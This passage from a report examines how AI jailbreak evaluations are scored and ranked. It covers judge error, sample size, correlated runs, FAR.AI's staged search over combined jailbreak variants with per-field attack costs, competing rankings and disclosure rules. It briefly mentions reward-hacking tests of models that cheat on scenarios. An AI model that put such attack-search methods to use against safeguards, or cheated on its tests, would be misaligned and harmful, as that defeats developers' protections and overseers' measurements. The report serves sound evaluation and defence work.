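Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, 730 in all. On the set that left out plain refusals, the method from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful attacks were not. Failed attacks made up most of that set, so a judge could be accurate overall even if many of the answers it flagged were failed attacks.

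The best method in that comparison, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. JADES came first on both sets, although its own developers had created only one of them and a competing method's developers had created the other.

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the judge a more specific task. It provides a scoring guide for each of 200 harmful questions, listing about four things or steps that a useful answer would have to contain, and the judge only checks whether each is present. The paper compares this with older methods on answers that had failed in recognisable ways, such as rephrasing the question. Using the scoring method of HarmBench, an older benchmark, a general-purpose AI model counted 64% of the rephrasings as successes, compared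 with 5% using the guides. These percentages are approximate because another AI model sorted the failures into types, and a few of the answers did contain some harmful information.

The guides also made the result depend less on which AI model judged the answers. When three models scored the same answers, their scores varied 76% to 88% less than under the older methods. Because AI models can agree and still be wrong, two experts also labelled 700 answers. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, and the main judge agreed with them 97% and 95% of the time.

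Some attacks with reported success rates above 90% did much worse on GuidedBench, where the best averaged about 30%. But these figures measure different things. GuidedBench counts an answer that contains half the points in its guide as half a success, whereas many older judges would count it as a full one. The new questions were also harder, because the researchers kept only those the models refused when asked plainly.

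Judge errors distort results more when an attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attacker collects 100 harmless answers to a request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this on one small model, where an attack that tries many variations of a request had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper suggests counting an attack on a request as successful only after it produces several flagged answers.

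The title refers to the finding that four automatic judges did little better than chance against human labels. But the researchers labelled only the 6,642 answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to score. The result therefore suggests that judges are unreliable on the doubtful answers that often decide a ranking, not that they are right only half the time in an ordinary test. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so a panel of judges is not a dependable remedy.

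A judge may also give the same answer different verdicts if its temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) is high. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. The attacks still ranked in the same order.

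Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates. The strict rule can instead make them too low. If a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 90% of the time, that answer has only a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the variation in their tests, but it wouldn't stop a judge from making the same mistake every time. Commercial models' answers may vary even at 0. Across 20 ordinary questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers matched word for word in only 58.5% of comparisons.

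The study is less useful for judging how large these effects usually are. It mentions 10 test prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, and its jailbreak experiments cover no closed models.

### How much could be luck

Even a perfect judge can't rescue a test that is too small. In the invented ranking from the start, attacks succeeded on 6 of 50 requests for Model A and 12 of 50 for Model B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

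0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.15.

These counts don't show which model is safer, because Model B's true rate could be anywhere from 27 points higher than Model A's to 3 points lower. The claim that A is "twice as safe" is just as uncertain, since B's rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.9 times A's.

Both models faced the same 50 requests, so the firm's records of which requests each model failed might be more informative than its published totals. If Model B failed all six requests that Model A failed, the models differ on six other requests, and B did worse on every one. Equally safe models would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. If no request was failed by both models, they differ on 18 requests, with B doing worse on 12 and A on 6. Equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

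A model that scores zero in 50 independent attack attempts could still have a true success rate near 6%. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 6%. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 1%. The limit is higher if the judge misses some harmful answers. With a judge like FAR.AI's, which missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), the true rate could be nearly 8% even if no answers in 50 were flagged.

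Small differences between safe models take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 4%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing one when the models are equally safe. The number of independent attempts needed on each model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

CAISI used 30 hacking requests, and GuidedBench has 200 questions. Tests of that size can reveal large gaps, but they can't reliably distinguish two models that both resist nearly everything. By the same formula, the invented firm would have needed about 160 requests per model to have a good chance of telling 12% from 24%. With 50 requests, its chance was about one in three.

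### Many runs of few scenarios

These calculations assume that each attempt provides separate evidence. But testers often run the same scenario many times or reword one idea into several requests, and the results then tend to be correlated. For example, a model that cheats on a scenario once will probably cheat on it again.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard adjustment. If a test has groups of m related attempts, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other (0 for no more than chance, 1 for identical), the tester divides the number of attempts by

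1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The result is roughly the number of independent attempts that would provide the same information. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

The resemblance can be much stronger than that. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI office assistants, ρ was 0.48 between attempts at the same task. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios. At the same ρ, 10 runs of each scenario would be worth about 47 independent attempts, 40 runs would be worth about 51, and no number of runs could raise the total above about 52. Gray Swan's ρ may be quite different, but repetition can add only a limited amount of information to any test with few scenarios.

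A tester who treats repeated runs of the same task as independent will report an interval that is far too narrow. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates the mistake with 20 simulated tasks, each with its own chance of success and each run 100 times. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1 point. Treating each task as a single observation gives about 6 points. The smaller figure is right only for someone who cares about just those 20 tasks, and a buyer usually wants to know how a model will behave in situations the tester didn't try.

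The tester can fix this simply by averaging the runs of each scenario and calculating the interval from those averages. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, recommends running each problem two or three times to see how much the results vary, then using the rest of the budget for more problems.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the requests are related. Suppose the invented firm had made its 50 requests by writing five versions of each of ten ideas, with a ρ of 0.3. The test would be equivalent to about 23 independent requests, and a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%.

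### Why ranks are less certain than rates

A model's rank depends on every other model's score, so a small error in any score can change it. Some model must also come first, even when all the models are equally safe. If ten models all had a true rate of 12% and a tester sent each one 50 requests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 14 points apart, which is wider than the gap between Models A and B.

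*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a publisher can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. The tester compares every pair of models, using a stricter standard of evidence to allow for the number of comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one place below all the models clearly better than it, and its worst possible rank is one place above all those clearly worse.

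Suppose attacks succeed on 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 of 50 requests for five models. The best and worst models are 16 percentage points apart, and chance would produce a gap that large between two equally safe models only about 3% of the time. But five models make ten pairs, so a common correction for multiple comparisons requires a probability below 0.5% for each pair. No pair meets that standard, so every model's rank could be anywhere from first to fifth. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that a model would get the same range with no data at all. These results give a buyer no firm reason to prefer the first model to the fifth.

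More data will narrow these ranges, but it won't make a model rank the same on every kind of request. A model may truly come second on fraud and eighth on weapons, and a buyer who cares about only one of them couldn't learn that rank from the average.

### The figures a report needs

To do these sums, a reader needs the following from the report:

- the number of different requests or scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and the number of successes, for every model
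- the result for each request on each model, under a code number if the request itself is secret
- which requests share a template, topic or scenario
- the judge's TPR and FPR on each model, with the number of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled to measure them
- the judge's version and temperature, and the number of harmful verdicts that counted as a success

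## One ranking read step by step, and whether other rankings agree

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 is a good ranking to check in detail because the nonprofit published its thresholds, its judge's error rates and the formula behind its dollar figures. The leaderboard compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, four leading models of that summer. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as reusable jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. It spent about $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one on either model would cost more than $14,000.

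### The requests and the filters

FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half include an explicit harmful purpose. AI models drafted most of the requests, and two outside experts rated each technical question. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

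FAR.AI also sent each request to every model ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each complied with one request, and Grok complied with 15. These requests are therefore much better than the 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, many of which were ordinary questions. FAR.AI wrote in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks but not quite of single requests, unless the judge wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's one failure.

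Anthropic's programming interface blocked every plain request before Fable 5 produced any text. Google's blocked at least 97% of the biological requests but almost none of the others, and xAI's also blocked far more in biology than in the other fields. This helps explain why neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Grok 4.5 had a universal jailbreak in biology, although both had many in the other four fields. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gave a similar explanation in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying that developers began with biology and that safeguards take about a year to refine.

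Fable 5's result therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's filters and would not apply to the model without them. The ranking also has no penalty for blocking harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would tie for first place. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to an older model.

### From 1,500 variants to a count

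FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations, which FAR.AI calls variants. It tested 1,500 variants, of which a program assembled 1,000 at random and one experienced red teamer chose 500. Trying all 1,500 on every request and all four models would have taken over two million attempts, so FAR.AI narrowed them down in three stages, separately for each model and field.

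1. Each variant faced eight requests and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks.

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants and 385 of the 500 expert ones passed all three stages in at least one field. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random variants and 231 expert ones did. None passed on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

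The random variants give 95% confidence intervals of about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1% to 3% for Gemini. The true intervals are somewhat wider because many variants share building blocks, but the expert variants rank the two models in the same order. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied on these counts.

The 75% threshold excludes near misses. A variant that succeeds on 50 of the 72 requests isn't counted, though it might satisfy an attacker who needs only one answer. Gleave said on the podcast that universal jailbreaks perhaps get too much attention for this reason. He added that finding a new jailbreak for every question is hard enough to deter many attackers.

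### From a count to a price

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the cost of its random search on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The averages differ nearly fivefold because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok and cost about 1.4 times as much on Gemini. The difference in search cost may reflect prices and answer lengths more than safeguards.

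An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of stopping at the first. Its imagined attacker picks variants at random, tries each on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker then tries the survivors on 103 requests in all, which is enough to have an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%. The expected cost is roughly

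price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of variants survive the first check and 6% are universal. The attacker averages 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant and tries about 17 variants, which costs about $15. If most of the successful variants are versions of a single idea, there are effectively fewer distinct jailbreaks to find, so FAR.AI raises the estimate. A correction factor of 2 would bring it to about $29.

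This method gives the following costs.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The choice of method can reverse the order of the fields. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest field, at $24 per jailbreak. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok broke. Both rankings could be right if many of the cyber jailbreaks resemble one another. The same post claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but that can't be right, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

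FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 figure using the standard upper limit for a score of zero. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the share of all variants that would work is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. But this is an average cost, and at a rate of 0.3%, someone who tried only 100 variants would have a 26% chance of finding one that works.

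The bound may also be too high. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who tries every variant on 103 requests and for one who drops bad variants after eight. By FAR.AI's own formula, dropping them early should make the search up to 13 times cheaper when almost every variant fails. If $14,200 is right for the first attacker, the bound for the second would be nearer $1,100.

FAR.AI's claim of a "hundredfold" gap is less well supported than its ranking. The claim compares an average cost per jailbreak on Grok with a doubtful bound from the other method, whereas the ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind its formula. FAR.AI also says that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its software, so they are useful for comparing models but not as market prices.

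### What the judge missed

FAR.AI's judge uses a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score each answer in three ways. An answer counts as a success only if it complies, serves the attacker's goal and contains at least half of the harmful points on FAR.AI's list for that request.

Five members of FAR.AI's own red team labelled 600 answers to check the judge. Two people labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement was good (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Against these labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If α is the share of requests on which a variant truly works, the variant will score 75% on average when

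0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α) = 0.75,

which gives an α of about 0.98. The stated threshold is 75%, but a variant has to work on nearly everything to have an even chance of reaching it. If the judge's misses are spread evenly, a variant that truly works on 90% of requests has about a one in six chance of passing the last stage, and one that works on 80% has about a 1% chance.

In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average and have less than a 10% chance of counting as universal. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because the same judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, and the filters blocked most plain biological requests.

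FAR.AI replies that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. This is convincing for Grok and Gemini, since the judge missed similar shares of successes on Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%). FAR.AI's labellers also read 100 random answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contain no successes, so there is no miss rate to compare for Claude or GPT. The sample included no answers from Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

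The labellers at first counted five of GPT-5.5's answers as successes, but the judge didn't. Reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts then reread the five answers and decided that none were successes. FAR.AI had reviewers reread only the 84 answers on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so the review could raise the judge's agreement with people but couldn't lower it. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%. Labellers from outside FAR.AI, reading answers from the models it actually ranked, would be a better check.

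Even so, the judge's errors can't plausibly explain the gap between the two pairs of models. If hundreds of variants had worked on the GPT and Claude models, 200 random answers would almost certainly have included some successes. A few universal jailbreaks could have gone unnoticed, because a sample of 200 would probably include no answers from any particular variant out of a thousand. The jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini are the most secure finding, because the judge has few false positives and often misses real successes, so it is more likely to have undercounted them than overcounted them.

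### Attacks and harms outside the test

FAR.AI fixed every attack in the ranking in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and tries again, because running them for so many variants would have cost too much. Gleave also says the omission was deliberate because the test was meant to set a minimum that any model should meet. He thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

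Others have jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article that Gleave co-wrote in August 2026, mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card, cited in the security company Penligent's blog post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those particular attacks. FAR.AI's zero is compatible with these findings because it applies to an attacker who combines known jailbreaks and never adapts them.

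FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less useful, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. Gleave cites ETH Zurich research in which some jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy on mathematics questions by up to 92%, and newer Anthropic research that found almost no loss in recent models. He concludes that nobody should rely on such losses for safety. That is sensible advice for developers, but readers still can't tell how much the 448 jailbreaks on Grok would have helped an attacker.

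Counting jailbreaks also treats them as equally serious. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft common scale for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. FAR.AI measured how widely its jailbreaks work and how easy they are to find, but not how much they add to what attackers can do, which the forum considers most important. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026.

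### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI set a pass mark for its test, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds, alone or in combination, can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is based on defences that some developers already use in their products, so a developer that fails can't easily argue that meeting it is impossible. The Google and xAI models that FAR.AI tested failed.

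Passing is much weaker evidence, as FAR.AI itself says. Developers can train their models specifically against the listed jailbreaks. The standard also depends on what the best developers are doing, so it doesn't establish how much protection would be enough to prevent an attack.

### Whether the ranked developers pay FAR.AI

FAR.AI takes money from AI developers. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, says it charges for-profit developers for consulting, at market rates where practical, and caps this income at 10% of its annual revenue. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but it says it will never sign one that limits what it can say about public models. It also worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Most of its money comes from other sources, including more than $30 million announced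 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

FAR.AI promises on its policy page to disclose what share of its revenue comes from developers, but the page gives no figure and names no clients. FAR.AI also promises to acknowledge funding in its papers. The leaderboard paper's acknowledgements list only the two firms that reviewed the requests, which suggests that no developer paid for it. Ruling out favouritism towards OpenAI or Anthropic would require a list of FAR.AI's clients for the past few years. Without one, the best check is whether publishers with different interests get similar results.

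### 0DIN's different order

One ranking from the same month seems to contradict FAR.AI's. 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, which pays researchers who find new ways to break models. It also sells security products, among them a tool that 0DIN advertises for screening prompts before they reach a model, so it has the usual interest of a security firm in finding weaknesses. In July 2026, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* listed "GPT-5.6" as the third most vulnerable of 22 models. Attacks succeeded on 617 of 1,697 probes, or 36%. (A probe is an automated version of a jailbreak or other attack that a researcher submitted.)

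The two publishers may not have tested the same model. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 in several variants, and 0DIN didn't say which one it used. OpenAI says the exact configuration of safeguards varies across the GPT-5.6 models, so a result for one variant may not hold for Sol.

The comparison within 0DIN's list is doubtful too. The other four models in its top five were tested on only 1,385 probes. If GPT-5.6 was tested on those 1,385 and 312 more, the shared probes could have succeeded against it anywhere from 22% to 45% of the time, depending on how many of the extra ones worked. GPT-5.4's 36% falls inside that range, so the list can't show which of the two resisted the probes better.

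The two scores would measure different things even if they used the same variant and the same probes. 0DIN reports the share of its attacks that succeed, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a dangerous field. 0DIN's bounty also covers prompt injection and leaks of training data. 0DIN accepts a submission if it scores 70% or more on any model in its programme, so its collection consists of attacks already known to work on at least one model. This puts the models that people attacked most at a disadvantage, as with the conversations that OpenAI replayed to Claude.

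By September, GPT-5.6 had disappeared from 0DIN's top five. A rate of 36% would have put it first, so 0DIN had either removed it or recorded a rate below 14%. GPT-5.4 now led the list with the same count as in July, 492 of 1,385. The average success rate across all models had fallen from 18.0% to 7.2%, but this doesn't show that models had become safer, because the two Llama models at the top of July's list had also gone and 0DIN was now counting 26 models instead of 22.

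0DIN's results for Claude are closer to FAR.AI's. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on three successive models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access in June under a government order, before 0DIN had finished testing. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with an additional filter, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. The 11 jailbreaks may have stopped working by then, or they may have worked on too few requests to count as universal. The second explanation is more likely for Opus 4.8, on which FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks.

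Outsiders can repeat part of 0DIN's test because Mozilla has released the scanner with some of the probes, as it announced in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*.

### Where the rankings agree

Earlier tests by people who could adapt their attacks found no unbreakable models. In the 2025 competition hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute, all 22 agents failed at least once. This was almost certain with 1.8 million attacks, or about 80,000 per agent. Even if each attack had only a 0.01% chance of success, an agent would have had less than a 0.1% chance of withstanding them all. The universal failure therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between the agents.

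The effort needed to break a model is more informative. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described the institute's own tests, which had also broken every leading system. Within half a year, the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Getting models to assist with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI later found the same pattern in Gemini and Grok.

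Rankings of particular developers agree more than you would expect from their headlines. The table includes older results for Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). It also includes the multi-turn attacks by Conley and Chang at Cisco, with the range for Claude taken from Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The F5 scores come from F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not* (2026). A dash means the source gave no comparable figure.

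| Ranking | Better score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (HarmBench), November 2025 | Higher | 0.92 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.98 (GPT-5) | 0.65 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.40 (Grok 4) |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 | Lower | 11–16% (Claude family) | 25% (GPT-5.4) | 73% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 88% (Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off) |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Lower | 0 (Claude Fable 5) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 448 (Grok 4.5) |
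| F5 Labs, August 2026 | Higher | 98.01 (Claude Fable 5) | – | – | 45.20 (Grok 4.5) |
| 0DIN, September 2026 | Lower | 14% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 36% (GPT-5.4) | 18% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 34% (Grok 4.20) |

Anthropic does better than xAI in all five rows, although the publishers used different models, requests and judges. F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last of all the models it ranked that month. This is the best outside support for FAR.AI's result, because F5 and FAR.AI tested the same two models within weeks of each other. The five rows are not entirely independent, since several publishers draw on the same public jailbreaks.

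OpenAI's position is less certain because it is close to Anthropic in three rows but worst in 0DIN's. One possible reason is that OpenAI's outer filters protect some subjects more than others. When FAR.AI sent plain requests, the filters blocked more than 80% of the biological and cyber requests but few of the others, so a collection of attacks on a wider range of subjects may meet less resistance. Another possible reason is that 0DIN tested an older model than FAR.AI did.

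Rankings differ when the attacker has a different goal. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 models lead Gray Swan's prompt-injection ranking, where the attacker is someone other than the user. F5 Labs describes a study of attempts to manipulate models' moral judgements. A small Llama model resisted best, with attacks succeeding 45% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers think larger models do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because neither test measured whether models help with weapons or hacking.

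Scores from the same publisher can also change a lot from month to month. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 16.25 in July, but F5's August article gave it 70.28. GLM-5.2 rose from 46.58 to 74.65 between the same two lists. Its weights were already public, so a change in F5's test is a likelier cause than a change in the model. A reader can compare models within one month's list but not across months.

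A developer's rank also doesn't carry over to its next model. FAR.AI has promised to test new releases, but by December 2026 all four developers had replaced the models in its July ranking. Grok 4.7 High ranks third in a later version of F5's leaderboard, with a score of 93.31.

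## Checking a result when the attacks cannot be published

A second team needs the exact attacks and settings to repeat a jailbreak test, and the model's answers to check the scoring. Publishing this material would give attackers a working method and, where an attack succeeded, the harmful instructions themselves. It could also stop anyone from repeating the test, because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. Such patching is one reason FAR.AI adapted public jailbreaks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* instead of copying them word for word.

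Suppose the small firm that ranked Models A and B publishes all 50 of its attacks, and Model B's developer blocks the 12 that worked. A month later, another team sends B the same 50 attacks and none succeeds. The team can't tell whether the firm exaggerated or the developer blocked the attacks, and B may still fail if someone rewords them slightly.

Tests of open-weight models stay repeatable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights that the developer can't patch. But for the same reason, a published attack on those weights will keep working indefinitely.

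### What each kind of sharing proves

The weakest option is to publish only the method and the counts. Readers can then check the arithmetic and the settings, and another team can build a similar test. But if that team gets a different result, nobody will know whether the difference came from the attacks or from the models. The counts also don't prove that the firm ran the test.

An evaluator can also send transcripts to the developer. FAR.AI did this privately for the models it broke, and let developers read the unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors. A developer has a strong incentive to object if a transcript is wrong or an answer labeled harmful is harmless. But the public learns little from a developer's silence, because the developer may prefer not to discuss a real weakness and has no reason to dispute a score that overstates its model's safety. The developer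 can also use the transcripts to block those exact attacks before anyone else tries them.

Vetted outsiders can be more neutral readers. FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to government bodies, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, who must state their intended use on a form. These readers can judge whether the requests were dangerous and whether the answers were useful. However, FAR.AI decides who gets a copy, and the public benefits only if one of them checks the work and publishes a verdict.

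A cryptographic commitment lets a firm prove later that it didn't change a secret test set. The firm puts its 50 attacks and a long random number in a file, then runs the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, with a date, before testing. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the attacks. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess about the contents. An auditor who later receives the file runs the same program and compares the strings.

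If the strings match, the file existed on that date and nobody has changed it since. The match doesn't prove that the attacks were sensible, that the firm ran them or that it reported the answers honestly. To show that the firm hasn't picked the most convenient of several sets, it would also have to list all its commitments in one public place and account for each.

A second team can check the result by rerunning a random sample of all the attacks and comparing the success rates. Rerunning only the reported successes can make an honest result look false. Suppose each of the 50 attacks has a 12% chance of breaking Model A on any try, and six succeed the first time. A team that tries those six once more should expect only 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 successes. Even a random sample of 20 attacks, each tried once, would produce no successes about 8% of the time, so the team should try each attack several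 times.

The rerun also has to happen before the developer gets the transcripts. This delays the fix, and attackers can keep using the weakness in the meantime.

The strongest arrangement is for a government institute to hold the tests and run them itself on each new model. It can keep some requests secret and compare a model's results on those and on the published ones. If the model does much better on the published requests, its developer may have trained it on them. The public still has to trust the institute, and governments can withhold results, as the Commerce Department reportedly did for months with CAISI's early tests of DeepSeek's R1. If institutes in several countries held the same tests, one government would find it harder to suppress or slant a result.

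### The Canadian proposal

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed a general rule for what three different audiences should see. It wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but to withhold dangerous information, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on.

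| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The test's purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and limits, and the evaluator's conflicts of interest |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and safety institutes | More sensitive material, including jailbreak methods, under suitable controls |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix |

When evaluators withhold a set of requests, the institute asks them to explain how they made and validated it, and perhaps to provide invented examples. FAR.AI's release fits this scheme fairly well because it includes the method and one sample request from each of the two sets, with the sensitive terms removed from one sample.

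The institute also argues that evaluators need to keep a large part of any test set secret, because a developer can use the published part to generate similar questions for training. It leaves the exact proportion open, but suggests that impartial third parties, including the national safety institutes, hold the secret part.

The proposal covers who may see the evidence but doesn't require anyone to check it, so a publisher could follow every recommendation without an outsider repeating any of the attacks. It also leaves open whether a second team should rerun the attacks before the developer learns about them.

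### When national institutes ran the same tests

Several national institutes have run the same tests on the same models, and their results give some idea of how closely two honest teams should agree. The institutes belong to a network with members in nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

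In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They used public tests of mathematics and reading, so they could share their work openly with one another. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the US. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

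The three teams also wrote different instructions for the reading test. The British team gave basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions and got 82.7.

The teams tested the same model, but in a ranking, a gap of six or nine points could easily look like a difference between two models. They explained the mathematics gap by sharing the kind of logs that jailbreak testers tend to keep private.

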